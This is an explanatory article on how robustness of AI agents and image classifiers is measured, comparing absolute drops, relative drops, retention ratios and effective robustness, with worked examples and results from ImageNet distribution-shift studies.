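# Relative degradation and effective robustness: are robustness gains just accuracy gains?

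## What it means for a robustness gain to be only an accuracy gain

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep performing when its inputs or surroundings differ from those it was trained or first tested on. Researchers usually measure it by giving a system the same tasks twice, first under normal conditions and then with something changed. For example, two AI agents that handle flight bookings and refunds might each receive the same 100 requests. While every tool works, agent X completes 80 and agent Y completes 60. When the booking system starts timing out and returning errors, X completes 64 and Y completes 42.

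X was 20 requests ahead before any tools failed and 22 ahead afterwards. Its later lead could come almost entirely from being better at bookings and refunds in general, without any particular skill at coping with a broken tool. If so, X's apparent advantage in robustness is only an advantage in accuracy.

Researchers who study image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into categories, met this problem before agents were common. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) explains it with two invented models. When the photographs change, one model falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the changed photographs, but Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust because it loses only 5 points, compared with 14 for the second. They call accuracy on the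 ordinary photographs a confounder because it also raises accuracy on the changed ones, and anyone who looks only at the latter score will mistake this effect for robustness.

### Agents, scaffolds and perturbations

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web. Most of the agents in this literature consist of a language model and a scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes the scaffold as mediating between the model and the outside environment and structuring the model's reasoning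 and planning. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used two scaffolds in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The one for customer-service tasks shows the model a list of tools and turns the model's output into calls to them. The one for general research questions runs a loop in which the model reasons, picks an action such as opening a web page or running code, and takes in the result.

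A score measures the model and its scaffold together, because the scaffold determines what the model sees and what it can do. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that repair software, treats robustness as a joint property of the model, the scaffold and the workload. A fair comparison between models therefore keeps the scaffold the same. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran all ten of its models in one scaffold for this reason.

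A perturbation is a deliberate change to the input, the tools or the environment that leaves the goal of the task intact. Rabanser and colleagues work with three kinds, and each has a simple example in their paper:

- **A reworded instruction.** One user asks a travel agent for a flight to NYC "departing Friday morning". A colleague wants the same trip and asks to fly to New York City, "leaving on Friday AM".
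- **A renamed data field.** The airline's database used to return a field called flight_number and now returns flightNumber. The content is the same, though an agent that relies on the exact old name will miss it.
- **A failed tool call.** A search service answers with an error, and the next web page times out. A robust agent tries again or turns to another search engine. A brittle one may take the error for an answer and report that nothing exists.

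The altered task has to remain solvable, otherwise the lost points can't be attributed to the agent. Xu and colleagues had a separate language model check that each alteration changed one element, kept the same goal, and left at least one way to succeed. When they removed information the task needs, a simulated user supplied it if the agent asked. Mahmud and colleagues rewrote the surrounding code without changing what the program does, for example by renaming local variables, and tested their rewriting rules by running the test suites of three software projects before and after.

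Distribution shift is the wider term for any difference, deliberate or not, between the data a model was trained or first tested on and the data it now receives. Taori and colleagues call a shift synthetic when somebody modifies existing images, for example by adding simulated fog, and natural when the images are unmodified but come from a different collection. Agents face natural shifts too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) includes among them drift in tool interfaces, which operators change over time, and adds that an agent's own actions can alter its environment. The renamed field above is a small, staged version of interface drift. Staging the change lets the experimenter hold the tasks fixed and vary one thing.

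### Measures of the loss

The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines robustness as stable performance under perturbations, adversarial interference and distribution shifts. This definition is reasonable, but it doesn't specify the baseline for judging stability, and the measures in use have different baselines.

All of them start from the same two numbers. The clean score, C, is the share of tasks that an agent solves under unperturbed conditions, or its mean reward if the grader gives partial credit. Of the two benchmarks that Xu and colleagues use, one gives partial credit and the other is pass or fail. The perturbed score, P, is the same quantity on the same tasks under perturbed conditions.

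The absolute drop is C − P, in percentage points. X loses 16 points and Y loses 18. Mahmud and colleagues use this measure for agents. Because an agent may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next with nothing changed, they run each task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. They take the difference between the two success rates for each task and average it over tasks.

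The relative drop, or relative degradation, is (C − P) / C, the share of the clean score lost under perturbation. It is 20% for X and 30% for Y. Xu and colleagues prefer it because an agent with a low clean score has fewer points to lose. An agent that solves 10 tasks in 100 can lose at most 10 points, so a small absolute drop would make it look more robust than it is.

The retention ratio is P / C, which equals one minus the relative drop. It is 0.80 for X and 0.70 for Y. Rabanser and colleagues cap it at 1, so an agent that scores higher under perturbation gets no extra credit.

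A third agent, Z, which completes 40 requests with working tools and 24 with failing ones, makes the pattern easier to see.

| Measure | Formula | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | C | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Perturbed score | P | 64% | 42% | 24% |
| Absolute drop | C − P | 16 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| Relative drop | (C − P) / C | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Retention ratio | P / C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

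X and Z have the same absolute drop, but Z loses twice as large a share of its successes. With other numbers, the absolute and relative drops can rank two agents in opposite orders.

The retention ratio is easy to confuse with a similar measure in *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots. That measure is the fraction of the tasks an agent solved under clean conditions that it still solves after the perturbation. Suppose that 36 of Y's 42 perturbed successes are requests it also completed under clean conditions, and 6 are new. Its retention ratio is 42/60, or 0.70, but its score on the *MAGMA-Bench* measure is 36/60, or 0.60. The benchmark's documentation warns that this figure should be read alongside the success rate, because each agent has a different set of clean successes.

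Unlike these measures, effective robustness compares an agent with others that have the same clean score. Taori and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers. It is a model's perturbed score minus the perturbed score expected from its clean score. The expected score comes from a baseline trend, a curve fitted to the scores of many reference models, so a model on the curve has zero effective robustness however high its perturbed score is.

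The example with the two image classifiers is therefore not enough to tell whether a loss of 5 points from 80% is unusually small or is what every model at 80% loses.

### Two readings of the question

"Are robustness gains just accuracy gains?" can mean two different things.

On the equal-score reading, the question is whether any agent does better under perturbation than others with the same clean score. On the retention reading, it is whether agents keep a larger share of their successes under perturbation as clean scores rise. These questions can have different answers, but they are easy to confuse because both concern the relation between C and P.

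Suppose that X, Y and Z are typical. Every agent that completes 80 requests with working tools completes 64 with failing ones, every agent at 60 completes 42, and every agent at 40 completes 24. The clean score then determines the perturbed score, so no agent has any effective robustness, and the answer on the equal-score reading is no. But the retention ratio rises from 0.60 for agents at 40 to 0.80 for agents at 80, so the answer on the retention reading is yes. In this case, robustness gains would be only accuracy gains, but more accurate agents would still be more robust in the sense that they lose a smaller share of their clean score.

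The reverse is also possible. Suppose every agent keeps 70% of its successes when tools fail, whatever its clean score, except for one agent, W, which completes 60 requests with working tools and 50 with failing ones. Other agents with W's clean score complete 42 requests with failing tools, so W beats them by 8, even though agents with higher clean accuracy don't generally keep a larger share of their successes.

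Dividing by the clean score therefore does not hold it fixed. Rabanser and colleagues present their robustness ratios as part of a set of metrics "independent of raw accuracy", though they concede that normalisation is only one of several ways to separate reliability from capability. In the example of X, Y and Z, the ratio depends only on accuracy, so a high retention ratio alone is weak evidence that an agent has robustness beyond what its accuracy explains.

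Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" as an umbrella term for robustness and related properties, such as consistency between runs. They also address the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model with perfect accuracy, which is trivially consistent, but answer that current models are far from perfect and that two models with equal accuracy can still behave very differently. For robustness, they don't need to concede even the perfect case, because the definitions of C and P allow an agent to complete all 100 requests with working tools and none with failing ones. If clean scores do predict perturbed scores, that is an empirical regularity, and checking for it requires scores from many models. Their point about equal accuracy relies on the equal-score reading, so testing it for robustness requires agents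 with matching clean scores, or a trend that can be used in place of matching.

### Choosing an agent and judging a method

Someone choosing an agent cares about the perturbed score itself. An airline whose booking system often times out wants the agent that completes the most requests during timeouts. X completes 64 and W completes 50, so the airline should take X, even though W has positive effective robustness and X has none. The source of X's advantage doesn't matter to the airline's customers. If only a fraction f of requests run into failing tools, the airline should compare agents on (1 − f)C + fP, which also has no separate term for robustness.

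The equal-score reading still matters to the airline for a more practical reason. Clean scores are often public, whereas running a perturbation test on its own systems takes time and money. If agents with equal clean scores also do equally well when tools fail, and higher clean scores go with higher perturbed ones, an ordinary leaderboard ranks the agents correctly under both conditions. If not, the airline would see Y and W tied at 60 and miss a difference of 8 requests when tools fail. The retention reading matters for how much a stronger agent is worth. X completes a third more requests than Y when the tools work, and about 50% more when they fail.

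Even if the airline ranks the agents correctly, the best one may not be good enough. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the standard should rise with an agent's autonomy, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful when a person checks its work but unacceptable when no one does.

A researcher judging a robustness method, however, needs to know whether it improves robustness beyond what a gain in general capability would. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), for example, combines a benchmark for tool-using agents with a training recipe that randomly varies the training conditions, and reports both the accuracy under each of 22 perturbations and the drop from the model's own clean accuracy. Suppose such a recipe takes an agent from Y's scores to X's. Its perturbed score rises by 22 points and its relative drop falls from 30% to 20%, which would look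 like a success in most papers. But if X, Y and Z are typical, any other training that raised the clean score from 60 to 80 would have raised the perturbed score as much. Better data or a larger model might have been cheaper. A recipe that takes the agent from Y's scores to W's adds only 8 points under perturbation, but it leaves the clean score unchanged, so those 8 points are better evidence that the method improves robustness.

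Taori and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work on image classifiers, which usually argued for a method by showing that it raised accuracy on a robustness test set. They also warn that a method can raise effective robustness while making a model worse. Suppose a training method lowers an agent from Y's scores to 40 requests completed with working tools and 30 with failing ones. The relative drop shrinks from 30% to 25%, and the agent completes 6 more requests with failing tools than the 24 typical of agents that complete 40 with working tools. But it also completes 12 fewer requests with failing tools than it did before the training.

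## How absolute and relative drops depend on the starting score

Researchers often treat a larger drop under perturbation as a sign of weaker robustness. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of evaluation metrics, does so and gives the example of a 20% drop in accuracy on unfamiliar data. For a model that starts at 80%, this could mean a fall of 20 points, to 60%, or a fall of a fifth of its score, to 64%. The ambiguity matters more when two models start from different scores, because the choice of reading can change which one counts as more robust.

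Suppose agent A solves 80% of its tasks under clean conditions and 68% under perturbation, while agent B solves 40% and then 32%. A has the larger absolute drop (12 points versus 8), but B has the larger relative drop (20% versus 15%). A's failure rate grows from 20% to 32%, or 1.6 times, and B's grows from 60% to 68%, or about 1.13 times.

The drops can also be measured in odds, the number of successes per failure. A's odds fall from 4 to about 2.1, and B's from 0.67 to 0.47. Statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds or logit, so that multiplying the odds by a given factor always changes the result by the same amount. A's log-odds fall by about 0.63 and B's by about 0.35.

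| Measure | A (80% to 68%) | B (40% to 32%) | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 12 points | 8 points | B |
| Relative drop | 15% | 20% | A |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.63 | 0.35 | B |
| Growth of failures | 1.6 times | 1.13 times | B |

B has the smaller loss on three of the four measures, but this is a weak argument for B because the measures define equal losses differently. We have to choose a definition before we can say which model lost less.

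### What counts as equal robustness

Comparing absolute drops makes sense if equally robust agents lose the same number of points whatever their starting scores, and comparing relative drops makes sense if they lose the same share of their successes. The other two measures assume that equally robust agents have the same fall in log-odds or that their failures grow by the same factor. The table below shows what an agent "as robust as A" would score under perturbation, given each assumption.

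| Clean score | Same points lost | Same share lost | Same fall in log-odds | Same growth of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 17% | 12% | impossible |
| 40% | 28% | 34% | 26% | 4% |
| 60% | 48% | 51% | 44% | 36% |
| 80% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 95% | 83% | 81% | 91% | 92% |

B's 32% is higher than three of the figures in the row for 40%, but lower than the 34% it would need to match A's relative drop. Some of the patterns can't hold for every starting score. An agent that starts at 20% already fails 80% of its tasks, so multiplying its failure rate by 1.6 would give an impossible 128%. Similarly, an agent that starts at 10% can't lose 12 points.

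Which pattern is plausible depends on how the perturbation causes failures. If it makes 12 of 100 tasks unsolvable, and every agent used to solve those 12, then every agent loses 12 points. If it gives each success the same chance of turning into a failure, every agent loses the same share of its score. Every agent's log-odds of success would fall by the same amount if all tasks were equally hard, the chance of success followed a logistic curve in skill minus difficulty, and the perturbation raised the difficulty by a fixed amount. Every agent's failure rate would grow by the same factor if failures were rare and each of their causes became 1.6 times as common.

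We need the scores of many agents, not just two, to determine which of these is right. This is why Taori and colleagues fitted a trend to the scores of their image classifiers, on axes scaled in log-odds, instead of choosing a formula in advance.

Most benchmarks for language models choose a formula for the drop. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark first known as PromptBench, alters the instructions given to language models by adding typos, synonyms or irrelevant sentences. It reports the relative drop, called the Performance Drop Rate, and rejects the absolute drop because tasks have different scoring rules and models start from different baselines. Dividing by the clean score puts a translation score and a classification accuracy into the same unit. But it also treats models that lose the same share of their score as equally robust, which is a separate assumption.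 *Brittlebench* (2026), another benchmark of altered prompts, reports each model's baseline and the signed change from it, so readers can calculate the other measures.

### Failures that become successes

All of these measures compare totals, so they don't show how many tasks the agent newly failed and how many it newly solved. An agent sometimes does better on the altered task. The new wording may be clearer, or the agent may solve the task only half the time and have failed the clean attempt by chance.

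Suppose that, under perturbation, a share a of an agent's successes become failures and a share b of its failures become successes. The agent keeps (1 − a)C of its successes and gains b(1 − C) new ones, so its perturbed score is

P = (1 − a)C + b(1 − C) = b + (1 − a − b)C

and its retention ratio is

P / C = 1 − a + b(1 − C) / C.

The last term is the number of new successes per original success. It is small for a strong agent, which has few failures that could become successes, and grows without limit as C approaches zero.

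Suppose a perturbation makes an agent fail a = 0.20 of the tasks it used to solve and solve b = 0.05 of the tasks it used to fail. An agent that solves 80 tasks in 100 loses 16 and gains 1, so it ends at 65, a ratio of 0.81. An agent that solves 20 loses 4 and gains 4, so it stays at 20, a ratio of 1.00. An agent that solves 10 loses 2 and gains 4.5 on average, so it ends at 12.5, a ratio of 1.25. All three agents have the same flip rates, but the weakest appears to benefit from the perturbation. The absolute drop also depends on the starting score, since it is 15 points for the strongest agent and zero for the agent that starts at 20.

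The retention ratio rose with the clean score in the earlier example of agents X, Y and Z, but here it falls. The ratio can therefore rise or fall with the clean score even if the perturbation breaks the same fraction of the tasks that each agent could solve.

We can compute the flip rates a and b from results for individual tasks, but not from C and P alone, which give one equation with two unknowns. The MAGMA-Bench measure, the fraction of clean successes that survive, is 1 − a. If several agents had the same a and b, their scores would lie on a straight line with intercept b and slope 1 − a − b.

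*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) counts flips in both directions for models that write code. It alters a function's name, its written description, or the syntax and layout of the code to be completed. Its Robust Drop is the relative drop, and its Robust Relative is the share of all problems on which the result changes either way. Both measures count a problem as solved under perturbation only if the model succeeds on every altered version. Robust Relative also counts a failure as having become a success if any altered version succeeds. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses the same two measures.

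Absolute and relative drops can rank models differently. When Wang and colleagues altered the descriptions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the model CodeGen-16B-mono fell from 30.5% to 12.8% and GPT-J fell from 12.2% to 3.7%. CodeGen had the larger absolute drop (17.7 points against 8.5) but the smaller relative drop (58% against 70%). Its result also changed on 35% of the problems, compared with 11% for GPT-J.

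The share of results that flip also depends on the starting score. In the flip model, this share is aC + b(1 − C). With the rates above, it is 17% for an agent that starts at 80% and 8% for one that starts at 20%, because the stronger agent has more successes to lose.

Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may overfit, because the average share of changed results in the CodeGen family rose from 27.9% for the model with 2 billion parameters to 35.9% for the one with 16 billion. The larger model also has a higher clean score, so we should expect some increase from that alone. For altered descriptions, the share rose from 21% to 35%. If the larger model had roughly the same flip rates as the smaller one, its share would be about 23%. The higher starting score therefore explains only a little of that increase, and correcting for it doesn't remove the concern about overfitting.

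### What a cap at 1 does to noisy scores

Capping the retention ratio at 1, as Rabanser and colleagues do, keeps values such as 1.25 out of the results. It also biases noisy estimates of the ratio downward, and therefore estimates of the relative drop upward.

If a perturbation doesn't affect an agent, the agent's true ratio is 1, but the measured ratio will sometimes be above 1 and sometimes below by chance. If it is 1.1 and 0.9 equally often, the average is correctly 1.0. Capping the ratio at 1 turns the 1.1 into 1.0 and lowers the average to 0.95, as if the agent had lost 5% of its successes. Averaging over more perturbations doesn't correct this, because the cap removes only the errors that favour the agent.

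The bias is larger for weaker agents. Suppose an agent has the same true success rate under both conditions and makes 100 independent attempts under each. The difference between its two scores has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points whether that rate is 80% or 20%, but 5.7 points is 7% of a score of 80 and 28% of a score of 20. By a normal approximation, the capped ratio averages about 0.97 for the stronger agent and 0.90 for the weaker one, so the weaker agent appears to have lost about a tenth of its successes.

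On the retention reading of the question, the direction of this error is dangerous because it can look like evidence that more accurate agents are more robust. Even if every agent withstood the perturbation perfectly, the capped ratios would rise with the clean score. Quadrupling the number of attempts roughly halves the bias. Reporting the uncapped ratio with an error bar avoids the bias, although that ratio has other problems when the clean score in its denominator is small and noisy.

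### Faults that accumulate over steps

An image classifier gives one answer per photograph, but an agent may need twenty actions for one task, and any of them can run into a fault. A simple model shows how this affects the retention ratio.

Suppose a task takes n steps. At each step a fault occurs with probability f, and the agent recovers from it with probability r, for example by trying again. If it doesn't recover, it fails the task. The chance of a fatal fault at any one step is f(1 − r), so the chance of getting through all n steps is (1 − f(1 − r))^n. If the faults are independent of each other and of everything else that can go wrong, then

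P = C(1 − f(1 − r))^n.

With f = 0.1 and r = 0.8, each step has a 2% chance of ending the task. Over 20 steps, the agent keeps 0.98^20 of its successes, or about 67%. It loses about a third of them, even though it recovers from four faults in five, because 20 steps produce two faults on average.

In this model, C cancels out of the ratio, as a constant share lost requires, but the ratio still depends on the number of steps. An agent with the same recovery skill that needs only 10 steps keeps about 82% of its successes. A 10-step agent that recovers from only 60% of faults has about the same ratio as a 20-step agent that recovers from 80%. The ratio therefore depends on both recovery skill and efficiency, since an agent that takes fewer steps meets fewer faults.

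A training method that only shortened the agent's path through each task would therefore raise the ratio and leave r unchanged. To find out whether a method taught the agent to recover, a researcher has to record every fault the agent meets and count how many it recovers from.

The starting score can also affect the relative drop through the mix of tasks each agent solves. Suppose a weak agent solves only 10-step tasks, while a strong one solves those and an equal number of 30-step tasks. Both recover from 80% of faults. The weak agent keeps 82% of its successes. The strong agent also keeps 82% of the short tasks but only 55% of the long ones, or 68% overall, so it looks less robust because it can solve harder tasks. Comparing the agents only on tasks that both solve under clean conditions would show no difference.

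The model leaves out that a retry is itself a call that can fail, that some faults do no harm, and that a single outage may hit many steps at once. Experimenters can also inject a fixed number of faults per task, in which case a shorter path no longer reduces exposure. These details change the numbers, but whenever faults arrive step by step, the retention ratio depends on how many steps the agent takes.

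### Floors and ceilings

Near the ends of the scale, scores no longer reflect differences in skill. A floor effect occurs when an agent already scores so low that a perturbation can hardly reduce its score. A ceiling effect occurs when the tasks or perturbations are so easy that agents of different ability get nearly the same score.

The floor can be above zero, as on four-option multiple-choice questions, where a model that guesses gets 25%. Suppose one model falls from 85% to 70% and another from 40% to 35%. Their relative drops are 18% and 12.5%, so the weaker model seems more robust. Subtracting the chance level reverses the ranking, because the stronger model lost a quarter of its 60-point margin above chance, while the weaker one lost a third of its 15-point margin.

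A low clean score also makes the ratio unstable. Zhu and colleagues tested whether altered prompts built to lower one model's score also lower other models' scores. For one type of word replacement, prompts built against T5 produced an average Performance Drop Rate of −1.39 on another model, Vicuna, with a standard deviation of 5.67. A negative rate means the score improved. For the average to be this low and the spread this wide, the perturbed score must have been about 16 times the clean score or more in at least one case. Since no score can exceed 100%, the clean score in that case can't have been higher than about 6%, and an average that depends on such cases is a poor measure of robustness.

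One remedy is to drop weak models from the comparison. Zhu and colleagues began with nine models and excluded three that performed too poorly even on clean prompts. But the results then cover a narrower range of starting scores, so they provide less evidence about how drops vary with the starting score.

When clean scores are near the ceiling, they don't show how much spare ability an agent has. Two agents may both solve 98% of an easy set of tasks, even though one could handle harder tasks and the other could not. When a perturbation makes the tasks harder, the first may fall to 95% and the second to 70%. The second agent is less robust by every measure above, but the gap may reflect a difference in general ability that harder clean tasks would also have revealed.

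Log-odds spread out the ends of the scale, which helps when comparing drops from different starting scores but also magnifies noise there. Going from 50% to 51% raises the log-odds by 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% raises them by 0.70. On a 100-task test, each change is one task. At 0% or 100% the log-odds are infinite, so the researcher has to adjust the score before using them.

A perturbation that is too mild also produces a ceiling. If every agent keeps at least 98% of its successes, we learn that these agents can handle the perturbation, but we can't rank them. A perturbation that is too severe produces a floor, with every agent scoring near zero. The most informative tests lie in between, but a perturbation that suits strong agents may be too severe for weak ones.

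### From AlexNet to ResNet

In an early case from image classification, the choice of measure decided the conclusion. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a copy of the test photographs from ImageNet, the field's standard collection, with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, applied at five levels of severity. They wanted to know whether accuracy gains since AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, had also made classifiers more robust.

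They defined two measures, both based on errors. For each type of corruption, the corruption error is a network's error rate summed over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet. This adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 types, so AlexNet's is 100 by definition.

The relative corruption error is the increase in a network's error rate from clean to corrupted images, divided by the same increase for AlexNet. Despite its name, it is a scaled absolute drop in accuracy, not a relative drop in the sense of (C − P) / C.

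ResNet-50, introduced in 2015, made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs, 23.9% against 43.5%. Its mean corruption error was also lower, at 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, but its mean relative corruption error was slightly higher, at 105.0 against 100. Some networks released between the two had even higher relative errors, including VGG-11 at 123.3. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that accuracy explained most of the improvement on corrupted images and that robustness in itself had barely changed.

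We can use their published figures to check this with the other measures. Averaged over all corruptions, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to about 21%, and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 39%.

| Measure | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Change from AlexNet to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 35 points | 37 points | slightly worse |
| Relative drop | 63% | 49% | clearly better |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.58 | 1.60 | almost none |
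| Growth of errors | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | clearly worse |

Hendrycks and Dietterich's finding of almost no change in robustness holds whether the drop is measured in points or in log-odds. If they had used the relative drop, which most agent studies now prefer, they would have reported years of progress on the same data, because ResNet-50 keeps about half of its accuracy under corruption and AlexNet keeps just over a third. They would have reported a decline if they had used the growth of errors.

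Other networks in the same study can be compared without relying on this choice. DenseNet-121 made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mean corruption error (73.4 against 76.7). Because its accuracy started lower and ended higher, its loss is smaller by all four measures. ResNeXt-50 had 22.9% errors on clean photographs, within a point of ResNet-50, and a mean corruption error of 68.2. With starting scores this close, the choice of measure makes little difference, and the gap in mean corruption error is too large for accuracy on clean photographs to explain.

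## Surveys of many models: accuracy under shift follows clean accuracy

Few pairs of models have clean scores as close as those of ResNeXt-50 and ResNet-50. To compare other models as if their clean scores were equal, researchers need a baseline trend. This idea came from an experiment on a different problem.

### The rebuilt test sets

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years improving image classifiers against the same two test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small images in ten categories). Some of that progress might have been overfitting to those particular images, since researchers could keep whatever changes raised the test score. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets in the same way as the old ones. Their 10,000 new ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, the original source, and from around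 the same years, and crowd workers selected them under the original instructions. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10.

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by about 10 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table shows eight of the ImageNet models, with the drops in accuracy calculated from the two scores.

| Model | Old test | New test | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Fall in log-odds |
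|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points | 13% | 0.62 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 points | 12% | 0.60 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points | 14% | 0.58 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 11.9 points | 15% | 0.60 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 11.8 points | 15% | 0.58 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 points | 17% | 0.57 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points | 22% | 0.50 |
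| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 points | 31% | 0.53 |

If the progress had been overfitting, the newest models, which came out of the most tuning, should have lost the most. In fact the order of the models barely changed, and the best ones lost slightly fewer points than AlexNet. Over all the ImageNet models, a straight line fitted the scores well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

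Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. Recht and colleagues concluded that growing overfitting could not explain the drops, though they could not rule out an equal loss from overfitting in every model.

They found a better explanation in how the photographs were chosen. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test, which differed in how many crowd workers had agreed that a photograph showed its labelled category. Compared with the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version with the least agreement and by 3.2 on the middle one, and rose by 2.1 on the version with the most. The photographs in all three were correctly labelled. On each version, scores on the original test predicted the new scores along a straight line, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

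Recht and colleagues also took the slope above 1 as a sign that more accurate models are more robust. This retention reading again depends on the measure, since PNASNet lost a much smaller share of its correct answers than AlexNet, but its log-odds fell further. The evidence on the equal-score reading does not depend on the measure. Models with similar scores on the old test set had similar scores on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 even a model trained to resist deliberately misleading images was almost exactly on the line.

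### Computing effective robustness

Taori and colleagues used this kind of line as the baseline trend for effective robustness. If β is the trend, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_clean(f)),

which is P − β(C) in the notation used so far. The eight models in the table are enough to work through a small example, with ResNet-152 as the model under test.

The calculation starts with a choice of reference models. Taori and colleagues fit β only to what they call standard models, which were trained on the usual ImageNet training set alone and without special robustness training. If the reference set included models with robustness training, the fitted line would already include part of the effect it is used to measure. Here the reference set is the other seven models in the table.

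The next step converts both scores of each reference model to log-odds. A straight line in plain percentages can't hold at every accuracy, because the formula above gives a negative accuracy for a model that scores 18% on the old test. Taori and colleagues also found that log-odds gave the best straight-line fits. Recht and colleagues improved their own fits by using the probit scale, a similar transformation based on the normal curve.

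An ordinary least-squares fit to the seven transformed pairs gives

logit(P) = 0.956 × logit(C) − 0.533.

ResNet-152 has a clean accuracy of 78.3%, or log-odds of 1.283. The line predicts log-odds of 0.694 under shift, or 66.7% accuracy. ResNet-152 actually scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is about +0.3 points. Taori and colleagues list +0.27 for it, using a line through many more models. With 10,000 test photographs, the 95% interval for a single accuracy extends almost a point on either side, so this result doesn't distinguish ResNet-152 from a typical network.

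A model can therefore lose accuracy under the shift and still have an effective robustness of zero. ResNet-152 lost more than 11 points, but its effective robustness is close to zero because other networks with the same clean accuracy lost about as many.

The companion measure is relative robustness. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the relative drop. If f is a model and f′ is the same model after some robustness method, then

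τ(f′) = acc_shift(f′) − acc_shift(f).

τ is the change in the perturbed score. A useful method should make both ρ and τ positive, because a general gain in accuracy can raise τ without raising ρ, and a method that makes the model worse can still raise ρ.

Adversarial training trains a network on images altered to mislead it. On a video test, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness (ρ) of +4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. The test counts an error if a network gets any frame wrong in a run of nearly identical frames. The adversarially trained networks did better than the trend predicts for networks with such low clean accuracy, but ordinary ResNet-50 networks still got more of the videos right.

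### What 204 image classifiers showed

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They count 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness method and 30 trained on much more data. These counts add up to 194, although their appendix lists 204 models.

Seven of the shifts are natural. Four use images collected separately from ImageNet's, including ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. Two are video tests of the kind just described, and one, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Most of the other conditions are synthetic corruptions, including all those in ImageNet-C.

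Other work had found that people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. An ideal classifier would therefore have no gap between the two, so the models' drop in accuracy is a real weakness and not just the result of a harder test.

On the four separately collected sets, clean accuracy predicted accuracy under shift well. The line relating the two had an r² (the share of variation it accounts for) of 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and for one set of video frames, and 0.83 for another set whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. Changing the architecture mostly moved models along the line, as did most methods designed to improve robustness.

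Many of those methods did improve accuracy on synthetic corruptions. One ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two ways of distorting training images, averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The two had almost the same clean accuracy (75.8% and 76.1%), so this difference of nearly 17 points is a large gain in robustness to corruption by any of the measures. On the new photographs in ImageNetV2, however, the effective robustness of the specially trained model was only 0.7 points higher than that of the ordinary one (−0.1 compared with −0.8).

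The same was true across the non-standard models. The correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and on synthetic corruptions was only 0.24, and with adversarial attacks it was −0.05. Training a network on images with altered colour saturation brought a narrow benefit. The network lost 1 point when the test images had altered saturation, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but on video frames it lost 18 points, compared with 19.

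These methods helped more on some natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet categories, the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix scored about 10 points above the trend. Gains on synthetic tests can therefore carry over to some natural shifts, but a good average over many corruptions was a poor predictor of which ones.

The main exceptions on the separately gathered test sets were models trained on much more data, and their gains were small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories of images scored 2.1 points above the trend, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images scored about 1.5 points above it. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored 0.2 points below the trend, and a network trained on the full ImageNet collection of over 21,000 categories scored 1.35 points below. The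 accuracy of EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model and also trained on 300 million images, fell by 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 the trend predicted.

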